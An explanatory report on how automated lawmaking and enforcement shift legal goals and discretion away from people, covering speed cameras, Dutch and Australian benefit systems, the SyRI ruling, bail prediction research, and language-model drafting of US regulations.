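# Keeping Goals and Judgment in Human Hands When Lawmaking and Enforcement Are Automated

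## How machines come to set goals in law

Automated lawmaking and enforcement is the use of software to draft legal rules, detect breaches of them, score people and impose penalties. Dutch officials were already using computers to process student grants in the 1960s, and cameras have helped police enforce speed limits for decades. Other uses, such as drafting rules with language models, are recent. Scholars of regulation call much of this field "algorithmic regulation". The lawyer Karen Yeung developed a widely cited version of the concept, and *Algorithmic regulation* (Ulbricht and Yeung, 2021) describes it as the intentional use of algorithms to influence behaviour or manage risk in pursuit of a goal specified in advance.

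In a constitutional state, legislators choose what a law is for, and officials apply it with whatever discretion the law gives them. When software does part of this work, the people who design or sell it, or the data it runs on, determine some of those choices, often without anyone having decided that they should.

Speed limits enforced by camera show how machines come to set goals in law. According to Allsop (2010), police in Great Britain first used speed cameras for enforcement in 1992, after a review of road traffic law recommended them, and the rollout later accelerated as part of a national road safety strategy.

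### Three levels of goal

The aim of a speed limit is safer roads. A speed camera's operational target is to register every reading above a set speed. The outcome in a single case is a fine for a particular driver.

The three usually agree, but not always. A camera on a straight, safe stretch of road may register thousands of readings and prevent no accidents. A driver who briefly speeds up to let an ambulance pass fits the operational target exactly, though few legislators would want that driver fined. Someone driving just under the limit in thick fog endangers others but never triggers the camera. Keeping goals in human hands therefore means keeping control at each level, because a parliament that has set the aim may still have no say over the other two.

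A machine can come to set goals in law without having purposes of its own. Before a speed camera can work, somebody has to decide how far above the limit a reading must be, how long drivers have to react when the limit changes, and what to do with a blurred number plate. Where the law leaves these points open, a designer or a vendor's default setting settles them. In systems that learn, patterns in the data do so. Martin Lodge and Andrea Mennicken, in their contribution to Andrews, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017), *Algorithmic Regulation*, argue that no algorithm is unbiased, because the initial default and the information available for updating it both matter.

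### Rules, standards and discretion

How much the law leaves open depends partly on whether it takes the form of a rule or a standard. A rule attaches a consequence to a fact that someone can establish without much judgment, as when the law makes it an offence to drive above 70 miles per hour. A standard, such as a duty to drive with due care, names a value and leaves someone to judge later whether conduct meets it. Discretion is an official's legal power to choose between outcomes after weighing the circumstances of a case. Standards require a good deal of discretion and rules require less, although a police officer who stops a speeding car may still be free to let the driver go with a warning.

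In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), the Dutch public administration scholars Bovens and Zouridis explain why a law's form affects how easily it can be automated. A law with an if/then structure translates easily into decision trees. A goal-oriented law only lists the interests that an official must weigh, and there is no obvious way to program the weighing. Agencies therefore automate rules first. Automating one step of a procedure then requires the agency to standardise the steps before it, which turns standards into rules.

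Even a plain rule is less complete than it looks. In one experiment, programmers enforcing the same speed limits wrote programs that issued very different numbers of tickets.

### From the patrol car to the collection agency

The political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for officials who deal with citizens in person and have substantial discretion over benefits or sanctions. He argued that such officials in effect make policy through thousands of small decisions. Bovens and Zouridis describe what happened to such officials in two Dutch agencies, one of which handled speeding fines.

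Until 1990, Dutch speeding cases fell under criminal law. A patrol officer stopped the car and gave a warning or wrote a ticket, depending on the impression the driver made. If the driver did not pay, the case went to a public prosecutor, who could reduce the fine or drop the case, and then to a court. A prosecutor satisfied that a traffic sign had been missing, for example, could reduce the fine.

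In 1990 the Netherlands moved minor traffic offences into administrative law and introduced a large information system to handle them. Cameras photographed number plates, police staff entered the data, and a new central collection agency issued the fines with no human intervention. Driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit brought a fixed fine whatever the circumstances, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign. A person assessed the case only if the driver appealed to the public prosecutor, which few drivers did.

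Bovens and Zouridis distinguish three kinds of agency. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials handle each case, and computers at most store the records. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials work through electronic forms and decision trees that leave them little discretion. In a system-level bureaucracy, nobody handles individual cases unless a citizen complains or objects, and the most important staff are the system designers. The speeding agency had become screen-level almost overnight and was moving towards the system level when they wrote.

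Automation also brought some benefits. Before it, street-level officials at the other agency, which awarded student grants, sometimes made arbitrary decisions. They gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. Software does not base decisions on such chance observations. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research that found that decisions were of better legal quality when expert systems fully supported them, and that most errors arose when the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too heavily.

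Their main finding, however, is that discretion moved to the designers, legal policy staff and IT specialists who define the vague terms, choose the categories and link the databases. These choices make policy, much as the decisions of the officer at the roadside once did. In the student grants system, the designers translated the scheme for travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court rejected their interpretation. The example is small, but the court was correcting a legal judgment that the designers had built into the program for every student at once.

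Two Dutch examples are not enough to establish a general rule. Bovens and Zouridis limit their claim to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases, and leave open whether teaching, nursing or ordinary policing will change in the same way.

### Goal displacement

The American sociologist Robert Merton described a related problem in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), long before computers reached these offices. He argued that a bureaucracy needs reliable conduct and so instils in its officials a strong devotion to the rules. Officials gradually become devoted to the rules themselves instead of the purposes behind them, which Merton called the displacement of goals. They then apply the rules to cases that the drafters never foresaw, and the features that make the organisation efficient in general make it fail in particular instances.

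One example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. The United States required five years of continuous residence for citizenship. The authorities held that Balchen had not met this requirement because the expedition had taken him out of the country, even though he traveled on an American-flagged ship as a member of an American expedition.

In automated enforcement, goal displacement occurs when a system enforces a measurable stand-in for a law's aim instead of the aim itself. In Merton's account, officials displace goals through habit and loyalty. A superior can in principle remind them what the rule is for, but a speed camera system contains the speed reading and the limit, and nothing that represents safer roads. The stand-in therefore replaces the aim from the first day unless people outside the system keep checking it against the aim.

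Gritsenko and Wood (2022), in *Algorithmic governance*, see such a shift in British and Cypriot speeding enforcement. Citing a 2008 study for the European Commission, they note that a driver caught by the automated British system receives a fixed penalty notice by post, whereas cases brought by traffic police went through the courts. They compare the notice to an invoice, which the vehicle's keeper can pay or contest. In their view, efficient payment takes priority over disciplining drivers who break the rules.

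This is an inference from how the procedure works and how its supporters justify it, and it does not establish that the roads became less safe. Stephen Glaister, then director of the RAC Foundation, a motoring research body, took the opposite view in the foreword to Allsop's report, writing that cameras demonstrably save lives and bring the Treasury no significant revenue. Both accounts may be right, since a system can process fines like routine bills and still slow traffic. Casualty counts, unlike counts of fines, might settle whether displacement has occurred.

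### Three stages and eight forms

*Algorithmic regulation* (Yeung, 2018) provides the most widely used classification of these systems. It builds on an older idea from the study of control systems that any regulator has to set a standard, gather information about what is happening, and act to change behaviour that departs from the standard. Yeung distinguishes two options at each stage.

The standard may be fixed or adaptive. The system may be reactive, using information about what has already happened, or pre-emptive, using predictions. It may respond automatically or only recommend a response. Two options at each of the three stages give eight forms, which the examples below apply to a speed limit.

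| Standard | Information | Response | Speed-limit example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Past conduct | Automatic | A camera registers a car above the limit and software posts the fine |
| Fixed | Past conduct | Recommended | A camera registers the car and an officer decides whether to prosecute |
| Fixed | Prediction | Automatic | Software in the car predicts a breach and cuts the engine's power |
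| Fixed | Prediction | Recommended | A score picks out likely speeders and an officer decides whom to warn |
| Adaptive | Past conduct | Automatic | The limit changes with traffic and software fines anyone above it |
| Adaptive | Past conduct | Recommended | The limit changes with traffic and an officer reviews each reading |
| Adaptive | Prediction | Automatic | The limit changes with traffic and cars likely to exceed it slow down by themselves |
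| Adaptive | Prediction | Recommended | The limit changes with traffic and an officer receives a list of likely speeders |

Real systems do not always fit this account. Ulbricht and Yeung report two objections that Rocco Bellanova and Marieke de Goede drew from security programmes that screen air passengers and bank transfers. First, officers single out a flagged traveller for further checks, which is more than a recommendation and less than a penalty. Second, the goal of "security" may never have been specified in advance and may shift as the programme runs. The second objection is more serious, because nobody can show that a system has departed from its goal if that goal was never stated.

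The most important distinction for control over goals is between fixed and adaptive standards. A fixed limit of 70 is public, so a driver can look it up and a judge can apply it years later. With an adaptive standard, people choose the purpose, and perhaps the permitted range, while the system sets the limit at any given moment. Ulbricht and Yeung describe such regulation as dynamic in form yet rigid in purpose. The choice of purpose therefore matters more than it does with a fixed standard, and it may not be the purpose the public assumes. After drivers had received fines on the M25 motorway, the Highways Agency explained in *Smart motorways and enforcing variable speed limits* (2015) that variable limits are there primarily to smooth traffic flow, reduce congestion and make journeys more reliable. Smoother traffic may well be safer too.

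Adaptive standards also make it harder to know what the standard was. In *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, a British ministerial statement of December 2025, Lightwood told Parliament of a delay between some variable speed signs and the cameras that enforced them. Highways News' *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for speeding* put the delay at around ten seconds, so a driver might pass a sign showing 60 while the camera still applied the earlier limit of 40. The error had occurred about 2,650 times since 2021, out of some 6 million activations on the affected cameras, and did not always lead to enforcement.

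This error rate is low, but the fault lasted a long time, and National Highways, the company that runs the network, reported it to the government only after a challenge to a speeding offence. An independent review later identified ten missed opportunities to bring the problem under control (Ames, 2026, *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence*). In November 2026 the Home Office revoked its approval of the camera type (Jervis, 2026, *154 speed cameras deactivated as drivers are wrongly fined*). For a few seconds at a time, the interaction of two machines had changed the limit that the police enforced, although nobody had decided to penalise drivers who obeyed the sign.

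### Decisions, scores and thresholds

The law often treats a system differently depending on what is left for a person to do. An automated decision is a decision about a person made with no meaningful human involvement, such as the Dutch speeding fine. A decision support system gives a score or recommendation to a person who formally decides. The British cameras are decision support, at least on paper, because the official guidance *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) states that the police examine the evidence and then choose the appropriate action. Drivers still wrongly faced enforcement. An officer who compares a recorded speed with a recorded limit will see an offence unless the evidence also includes what the sign displayed.

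The legal standard of "meaningful" human involvement separates a real human decision from merely formal approval of an automated result. Bovens and Zouridis describe how, by the early 1980s, Dutch grant officials were still formally responsible for each award but in practice pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed.

Profiling means using data about a person to predict or evaluate their conduct or circumstances. A police force that scored vehicle owners on how likely they were to speed next month would be profiling. A speed camera does not profile anyone, because it measures one car at one moment. A profiling model's target is the recorded outcome it learns to predict, such as a past speeding fine. (This differs from the operational target described earlier, which is what the whole system works towards.) The threshold is the score above which the authority flags a person or acts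 against them. For a camera, the score is the speed reading. A false flag is a person whom the system flags even though they have done nothing wrong, such as the driver who kept to the 60 on the sign.

### Four routes by which goals move

Machines can come to set a law's goals as early as the drafting stage. Legislators, or the software that assists them, may word a rule so that a machine can apply it, and in doing so lose part of the rule's aim. The Dutch reform of 1990 replaced an individual judgment with a fixed fine. This was done openly, by statute, but Bovens and Zouridis note that there was never an explicit debate on whether the wider transformation was desirable.

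Next, a programmer turns the finished text into code and has to resolve whatever the text leaves unclear, as happened with the students' travel expenses. Those decisions change the law's effect without changing its wording.

The choice of threshold and target can also change the goals of a law. If the speed limit is 70 and a police force sets its cameras to trigger at 80, it has created a tolerance that does not appear in the statute. If it then lowers the trigger to 72 because a new computer can process more fines, it has changed enforcement policy for every driver on the road, although to the technician this looks like a change of setting. The choice of target, meaning what a model is built to predict, can have larger effects. A model that predicts fines will send patrols to different places than one that predicts collisions, and only collisions bear directly on the aim of the law.

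Machines can also come to set goals by learning from past enforcement. Records of speeding fines reflect where the police placed cameras and whom they stopped, as well as who drove too fast. A model trained on these records reproduces the police's earlier priorities as if they were facts about drivers. If the model then directs patrols, the new fines will seem to confirm what it learned.

An auditor or a judge can trace some of these routes much more easily than others. Drafting produces a text that a parliament can vote on. Someone with access and the necessary skill can at least read code and thresholds. A priority that a model has learned from old records may not be written down anywhere, and an auditor then has to reconstruct it from the training data and from which people the system flags.

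## Deciding what may be automated

Before an agency picks a model or a vendor, somebody has to decide whether a machine may make the decision. They can settle most cases by asking four questions in order: whether the law authorises a machine to decide, whether the provision calls for judgment, whether the relevant facts are available as reliable data, and whether the agency can undo a mistake. The order matters because a good answer to a later question cannot make up for a bad answer to an earlier one. For example, even an agency with perfect records may not automate a decision that parliament reserved for an official.

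Suppose a country pays a housing benefit and requires every recipient to declare their income by 31 March. Three provisions deal with late declarations. A recipient who declares late owes a fixed penalty of 50 euros. No penalty is due if the recipient had a reasonable excuse. The agency may also waive a penalty that would cause hardship.

### Four questions

Many statutes give a power to a minister or an officer, and it is doubtful whether a computer can exercise that power. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for Australian officials who commission federal bills, therefore calls for express legislative authority whenever a system itself makes a decision under legislation. The statute must also identify, by position or title, a person who bears ultimate responsibility, and it usually does so by treating the computer's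 decision as that person's own.

Such authority is not hard to obtain. By 2024, Australian statutes contained 46 provisions that let a computer make decisions, according to *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to a Senate committee by Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026). They object that parliament added these provisions ad hoc, many without safeguards.

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel separates decisions based on objective criteria from those that require an evaluation, such as whether a person is "fit and proper" or has made reasonable efforts. Brennan and colleagues illustrate the difference with two versions of a benefit. In the first, everybody listed as a citizen in a certain database qualifies, so a clerk or a program can look up the name and get the same answer. In the second, citizens qualify if they would otherwise be at risk of poverty,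 so somebody has to judge each person's prospects. A program can apply a formula to the second version, but it may then break the law it is meant to apply. Administrative lawyers call this "fettering a discretion", which means applying fixed criteria inflexibly where the law requires a decision on the merits of each case.

Whether a decision may be automated depends partly on whether the agency's records establish the fact that matters in law. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes Waterproof, a Dutch project launched in 2005. It checked the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities by linking their details to water companies' consumption figures. Water use is some evidence of how many people live at an address, but a low reading may also come from a frugal tenant or one who spent two months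 in hospital, and the reading alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

Whether a mistake can be undone depends on what the person loses before it is corrected. An agency can refund 50 euros, but it cannot easily give back a home that someone lost after a benefit stopped. Automated mistakes can also affect more people. An officer who misreads a rule affects the people on one caseload, but the same error in a program can affect everyone on the scheme before the first complaint arrives.

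### Sorting the three provisions

| Provision | Judgment needed | Data | Undoing an error | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed late penalty | None | Date of receipt | Refund | Software |
| Reasonable excuse | Whether the excuse is good enough | Records exist for a few excuses | Refund, if the recipient objects | Software for some acceptances, otherwise a person |
| Hardship waiver | What counts as hardship, and whether to waive | Partial and often out of date | Difficult once debts have built up | A person |

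Software needs legal authority before it can decide any of the three. The penalty is the easiest to automate, but the date of receipt can be misleading. If the agency's website fails on the evening of 31 March, the log will show a late declaration from someone who tried to file on time.

A larger difficulty is that the penalty was meant to be applied together with its exceptions. If software imposes it at midnight and a person considers excuses only when someone objects, the exceptions will protect mainly those who know about them and have the energy to object. Much the same happened to the Dutch drivers, whose fines a person reviewed only if they appealed, and few did. The agency could instead ask each recipient who is late for their reasons before the penalty takes effect.

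Some excuses leave reliable records, such as a hospital admission or a logged failure of the website, and software could use these to cancel a penalty without involving anyone. But the absence of a record proves very little, so software should not reject an excuse. Brennan and colleagues would allow a narrow exception of this sort, where automated discretion clearly benefits the person. They note, though, that all the government's examples for the disability scheme bill they were examining involved rejecting a claim.

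The hardship waiver is the least suitable for automation. The word "may" leaves the agency a choice even after it has established hardship, and an income figure does not show whether a recipient has savings, debts or relatives who can help. The agency could program a cut-off, say an annual income below 15,000 euros, but that would replace the waiver with a different rule. A parliament could enact that rule after debating who would lose by it, but an agency that writes it into software adopts it without a vote.

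### Where legal systems draw the line

Germany comes closest to making the second question a legal test. Under section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, Lexmea online edition), an authority may issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and there is neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". Discretion concerns the outcome, while a margin of assessment is latitude in judging whether a condition is met. Examiners have this latitude when they mark a paper, and the courts largely defer to them.

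The hardship waiver clearly fails this test. The reasonable excuse is less certain. German courts normally review an authority's reading of a vague term in full, so the authority has no margin of assessment in the technical sense, and section 35a, read literally, might allow a machine to decide what is reasonable. Most German social benefits fall instead under section 31a of Book X of the Social Code, which allows full automation unless something about the case calls for an official to handle it. The agency must also consider relevant facts that the claimant has supplied and the automatic procedure would miss.

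*Germany* (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026) describes the intended benefit of such rules: civil servants become something like process managers, who concentrate on atypical cases and tasks that need human judgment and empathy. But section 35a restricts only fully automated decisions, so an authority can avoid its restrictions by having an official approve each result, however quickly.

Canada closes that gap by applying its federal rules to both full and partial automation, even where an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Under these rules, what may be automated also depends more on the consequences than on the wording of the law. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an impact assessment and publish the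 results before it puts a system into production. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The score places the system on one of four levels, which range from brief, reversible effects on people to permanent ones.

Requirements grow with the level. The Government of Canada (2025) requires peer review from level 2 upwards, and at levels 3 and 4 a person must make the final decision. The law firm Osler lists extra training, backup systems and approval by senior officials as further measures that may apply. Canada could therefore automate a small discretionary decision that section 35a would forbid automating in Germany. The Canadian approach has the advantage of restricting the automation of purely mechanical rules with severe effects, which the German test allows. Its weakness is that departments answer the questionnaire about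 their own projects. The legal scholar Ben Green has proposed a stricter rule that would require an agency to justify a system and win approval before adopting it.

Australia has drafting guidance but no general statute. In July 2026 Rowland, Wells and colleagues, in *AI Consumer safety priorities*, committed the government to developing a framework to "better regulate" automated decisions in federal agencies, but the announcement contained no rules. Researchers at the ADM+S Centre, which studies automated decision-making, point out that a royal commission had recommended regulation three years earlier, after Robodebt, an unlawful automated debt scheme. *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), from the Attorney-General's Department, records that the government had also held a public consultation, which closed in January 2025.

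Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) presents it as a single government-wide standard, with mandatory human override for high-risk decisions. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgments, with exceptions, and would require a risk assessment beforehand. The bill would thus combine the German test with the Canadian one. It would not itself authorise any automation, so an agency would still need a power from another law.

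Parliament had meanwhile moved in the opposite direction for one large programme, the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disability support. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *The NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026* confirms that a bill reforming the scheme has passed. As introduced, the bill allowed the scheme's chief executive to use computer programs for actions that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment or forming a state of mind. Brennan and colleagues knew of no precedent for this in Australian law. The minister could extend automation to further provisions by legal instrument, and only the chief executive personally could replace a wrong result.

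The government argued that automation would make the scheme's services more timely and efficient, and its explanatory memorandum described human oversight of the final decision as a suitable check. Brennan and colleagues reply that the bill's text did not require staff to provide such oversight. A later amendment, described in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), requires the chief executive to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. That gives participants some warning, but hardly enough time to contest a system's design.

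### The European bans

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 prohibits some uses of AI even if national law authorises them. One is social scoring, which means rating people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, where the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did. A city would risk breaching this ban if it used an AI-generated score to cut a resident's housing benefit because of unpaid library fines. The Act also prohibits using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

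The word "solely" leaves room for dispute, since an authority may argue that adding one fact about a suspect takes its system outside the ban. The Act's definition of AI also generally excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so the Act probably wouldn't cover the 50-euro penalty, no matter how many people it was applied to.

A category of "high-risk" systems falls between the banned systems and ordinary software. It includes systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits and several used in policing and the courts. These are lawful, but their providers and users have duties on matters such as data quality and human oversight.

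The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were due to follow on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as benefits and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

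### Why a Dutch court struck down SyRI

A statute does not always settle whether the government has authority, because the statute may itself breach higher law. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI, from the Dutch for "system risk indication", to look for benefit, tax and labour fraud. The system had a legal basis from 2014. Municipalities, benefit agencies and the tax administration could together ask the Minister of Social Affairs to link their files. The files could include seventeen categories of data, from employment and housing to civic integration, and The Hague District Court found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside them.

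Software compared the linked files with a risk model that assigned points to each indicator, with more points for less probable ones. A total above a fixed threshold produced a potential hit, which analysts at the labour inspectorate checked for errors. The minister then issued a risk report marking the person as worth investigating. The report could stay on a register for two years, and the law did not require anyone to tell the person about it.

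In February 2020 the court held that the legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted the government's arguments that fraud was costly, that fighting it was a legitimate aim, and that using risk profiles was not unlawful in itself. But it ruled against the legislation because outsiders could not verify how the system worked and the safeguards did not make up for that.

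The government had kept the model and its indicators secret, arguing that people would otherwise adjust their conduct. The judges therefore could not confirm its claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree, and they did not see how flagged people could defend themselves. They also saw a risk that the model would link fraud to low income or an immigrant background, especially since the authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The analysts' check for false flags did not solve the problem, because their method for making the final selection was also secret.

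There was also no independent review. Each participating agency judged whether its own data were necessary, and nobody outside the agencies assessed the combined intrusion before a project began. A steering group gave non-binding advice, but its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

The ruling is narrower than its reputation suggests. The court found that nobody could rule out discrimination by SyRI, not that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. It left open whether a risk report was an automated decision under European data protection law, and it did not strike down agencies' general power to share data. The case shows that a legislature can authorise a system without deciding whom it will treat as suspect. The Dutch parliament had approved the aim of fighting fraud and a list of data, but the law did not specify which facts would make a person suspect, and officials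 chose those facts in private.

It is uncertain whether the AI Act would have stopped SyRI. If the government's description was accurate, the system may have been too simple to count as AI.

### The case for automating a judgment

All these limits protect human judgment, which is sometimes poor. Even Chaney, quoted in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, accepts that automation can process routine decisions faster and more consistently than people. A stronger argument for automation comes from research on bail, where judges use their discretion to decide within minutes whether to release someone.

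In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues (2018) studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider the risk that the defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained a model to predict that risk from the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race.

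In the simulation, releasing defendants in order of predicted risk, lowest first, cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9 per cent with no rise in failures to appear. Judges had released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

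The researchers also built a second model that predicted what the judges would do. Releasing people according to its predictions worked better than the judges' actual decisions, probably because the judges reacted to details, perhaps a defendant's manner in the courtroom, that were less informative than they supposed. The Dutch official who refused to believe that a student with a car needed a grant may have made a similar error.

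These results have a problem that the researchers call selective labels. The records show who came back to court only for defendants whom a judge released. Judges may have jailed others for good reasons that aren't in the data, and a model that estimates their risk from similar defendants who were released will underestimate it.

To reduce the problem, the researchers used the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random and some judges are much more lenient than others. They started with the people released by the lenient judges, whose outcomes were on record, and let the model choose whom else to jail until its jailing rate matched that of a stricter group. The model's choices prevented more failures to appear than the stricter judges' choices had. This comparison requires no guesses about jailed defendants, but it tests only how well the model picks additional people to jail. The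 headline figures also depend on releasing people whom judges had jailed, and the researchers had to estimate those people's outcomes from similar defendants who went free. The gains would shrink if the jailed defendants were riskier in ways that only the judge could see.

Judges also pursue more than one goal. A judge may jail a defendant who is likely to return to court but might threaten a witness, or release one who is less likely to return but cares for a small child. Both decisions look like mistakes if court appearances are the only measure. The researchers tested some other goals and found that the model could also reduce re-arrests, including for violent crime, and lower racial disparities in jailing. They could not test goals that the data did not record, such as keeping a family together.

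The objection has less force where the law lets judges consider only the risk of flight, as in New York at the time, because a judge who pursues other aims is departing from the statute. Where judges may also weigh public safety or family circumstances, somebody has to decide how many missed court dates justify a month in jail for a person who has not been convicted. Bail records cannot settle that question, however many there are. The study measures how much improved prediction could help carry out the decision once someone has made it.

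## Drafting and repealing rules with language models

Officials and legislative drafters have traditionally written rules like the three housing benefit provisions. Some now use large language models, which generate text by predicting likely next words and can produce a complete draft in minutes. Any complete rule contains policy choices, so the draft will too, and the official who asked for it may not notice them.

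### From an idea to a rule in force

In the United States, Congress passes statutes and federal agencies write detailed regulations under them. The Administrative Procedure Act sets the default procedure, which Ascher (2026) summarises in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*. An agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and issues a final rule with a detailed justification, which courts can review. Suppose the housing benefit agency had to make its rule on late declarations this way.

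Drafting a rule starts with a description of the problem. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) warns that models tend to build on the premises in a prompt instead of questioning them. An official who asks a model how to stop recipients from declaring late will probably get an answer about deterrence, while one who asks why recipients declare late may get an answer about a confusing form.

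When the model next lists options, it might offer a penalty, a warning letter and a grace period, because people have written a lot about such measures. It might leave out a less familiar idea, such as taking income figures directly from tax records so that nobody has to declare anything. The official then chooses freely, but from a list shaped by what other people have written.

The wording of an exception can change who is penalised, even when the choice looks like a matter of drafting technique. A model could draft an exception for recipients who had "a reasonable excuse" or for those who had "an illness confirmed by a doctor". Both are competent drafting, but the second penalises a recipient whose mother died that week. A drafter with software in mind may still prefer the second because it is easier to automate.

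Suppose the model also summarizes 5,000 public comments on the rule, and twenty of them point out that the online form does not work with the screen readers that blind people use. If the model files those twenty under "complaints about the website", the official may never learn that the rule will fine blind recipients for a fault in the form. But a good summary might bring out a point that a tired official would have missed.

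Years later, another official may ask a model which rules to repeal, and the answer will depend on the test in the prompt. A hardship waiver that Congress allowed the agency to create, but did not require, would fail the test "does a statute require this?" but might easily pass "does this prevent serious harm?" Repeal normally follows the same procedure as a new rule. In a letter to the transport secretary objecting to a repeal unrelated to AI, Rep. Simon's office (2026) points out that the Act's requirement of notice and comment also covers "repealing" a binding rule.

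### Gemini at the Department of Transportation

In December 2025, more than 100 employees of the US Department of Transportation attended a demonstration of how Google's Gemini model could write regulations. The department's rules include safety requirements for aircraft and gas pipelines. In January 2026, ProPublica disclosed the department's plan to use Gemini to write rules, drawing on records and interviews with six employees. One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work and staff could do the rest. Another recalled the presenter using the phrase "word salad" for most of what goes into the preambles, where agencies justify their rules.

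Complex regulations can take months or years to write. At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, set a target of 30 days from an idea to a draft ready for review by the White House's regulatory office. He said that getting a draft from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. According to the meeting notes, he also said that the department did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one, only one that was "good enough."

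For the demonstration, the presenter took a topic from the audience and typed keywords into Gemini, which produced something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that it lacked the rule itself, the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. This is one person's memory of one demonstration. A newer model would probably supply the missing text, but it would also have to make policy choices, because a few keywords do not specify whom a rule should bind or what it should excuse.

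Staff objected that the work requires knowledge of the subject, statutes, existing regulations and case law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. One said their job would apparently be "to proofread this machine product". Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, since President Trump returned to office. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America argued that the loss of experts across government made the plan especially problematic.

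An employee told ProPublica that the department had by then gone beyond a demonstration and used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which was still unpublished. Zerzan called the department the "point of the spear" of a wider federal effort, but four senior technology officials knew of no plan to extend the practice to other agencies, and one dismissed the claim as marketing. In August 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) issued a general policy on its internal uses of AI, with high-level directives for its component agencies. Outsiders still cannot easily tell whether staff used Gemini for a particular rule, and Ascher urges advocates to press the department for disclosure in comments and in court.

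### The plan to delete half of federal regulations

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led until May 2025. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported on an internal DOGE presentation about an AI tool for deregulation. According to the excerpt in Public Citizen's *WaPo*, the goal was to eliminate half of all federal regulations by 20 January 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration. The tool would analyse about 200,000 regulations, of which DOGE expected to cut about 100,000. Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool* adds that each agency was to finish its own list in under four weeks, and DOGE would then combine these into a single "delete list".

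The presentation said that in trials, the tool had produced decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and had written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Lambert's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations* quotes the Post's report that three HUD employees confirmed an AI tool had recently reviewed hundreds of lines of regulation, perhaps more than a thousand. One employee said that in a couple of places the tool had wrongly found the agency's wording to be outside the statute. In a statement reproduced by The Daily Beast, a HUD spokesperson replied that the department did not intend to replace the judgment and discretion of staff.

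The campaign group Democracy Forward later obtained the instructions that HUD staff received, which appear in HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026). The tool, named after DOGE associate Christopher Sweet, fills a spreadsheet with one row for each section of regulation and marks whether a statute requires that section. Staff agree or disagree with the marking, or exclude the section from the exercise. If they keep the section, they consider which of its clauses to delete. The software then drafts the proposed rule. After the public comments, it groups the comments into arguments, and staff select the ones they want in the final rule. A draft of that rule arrives by email within minutes.

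According to the slides, agency staff "make all the decisions". This is formally true, but the instructions describe deletion as "the default case". They ask for three or four sentences of explanation to keep a section that the tool has marked for deletion, one sentence to delete a section that the tool would keep, and a single word to agree with the tool. Reviewers already tend to follow a machine's output (automation bias), and these instructions give them another reason to, especially if they have hundreds of rows to get through.

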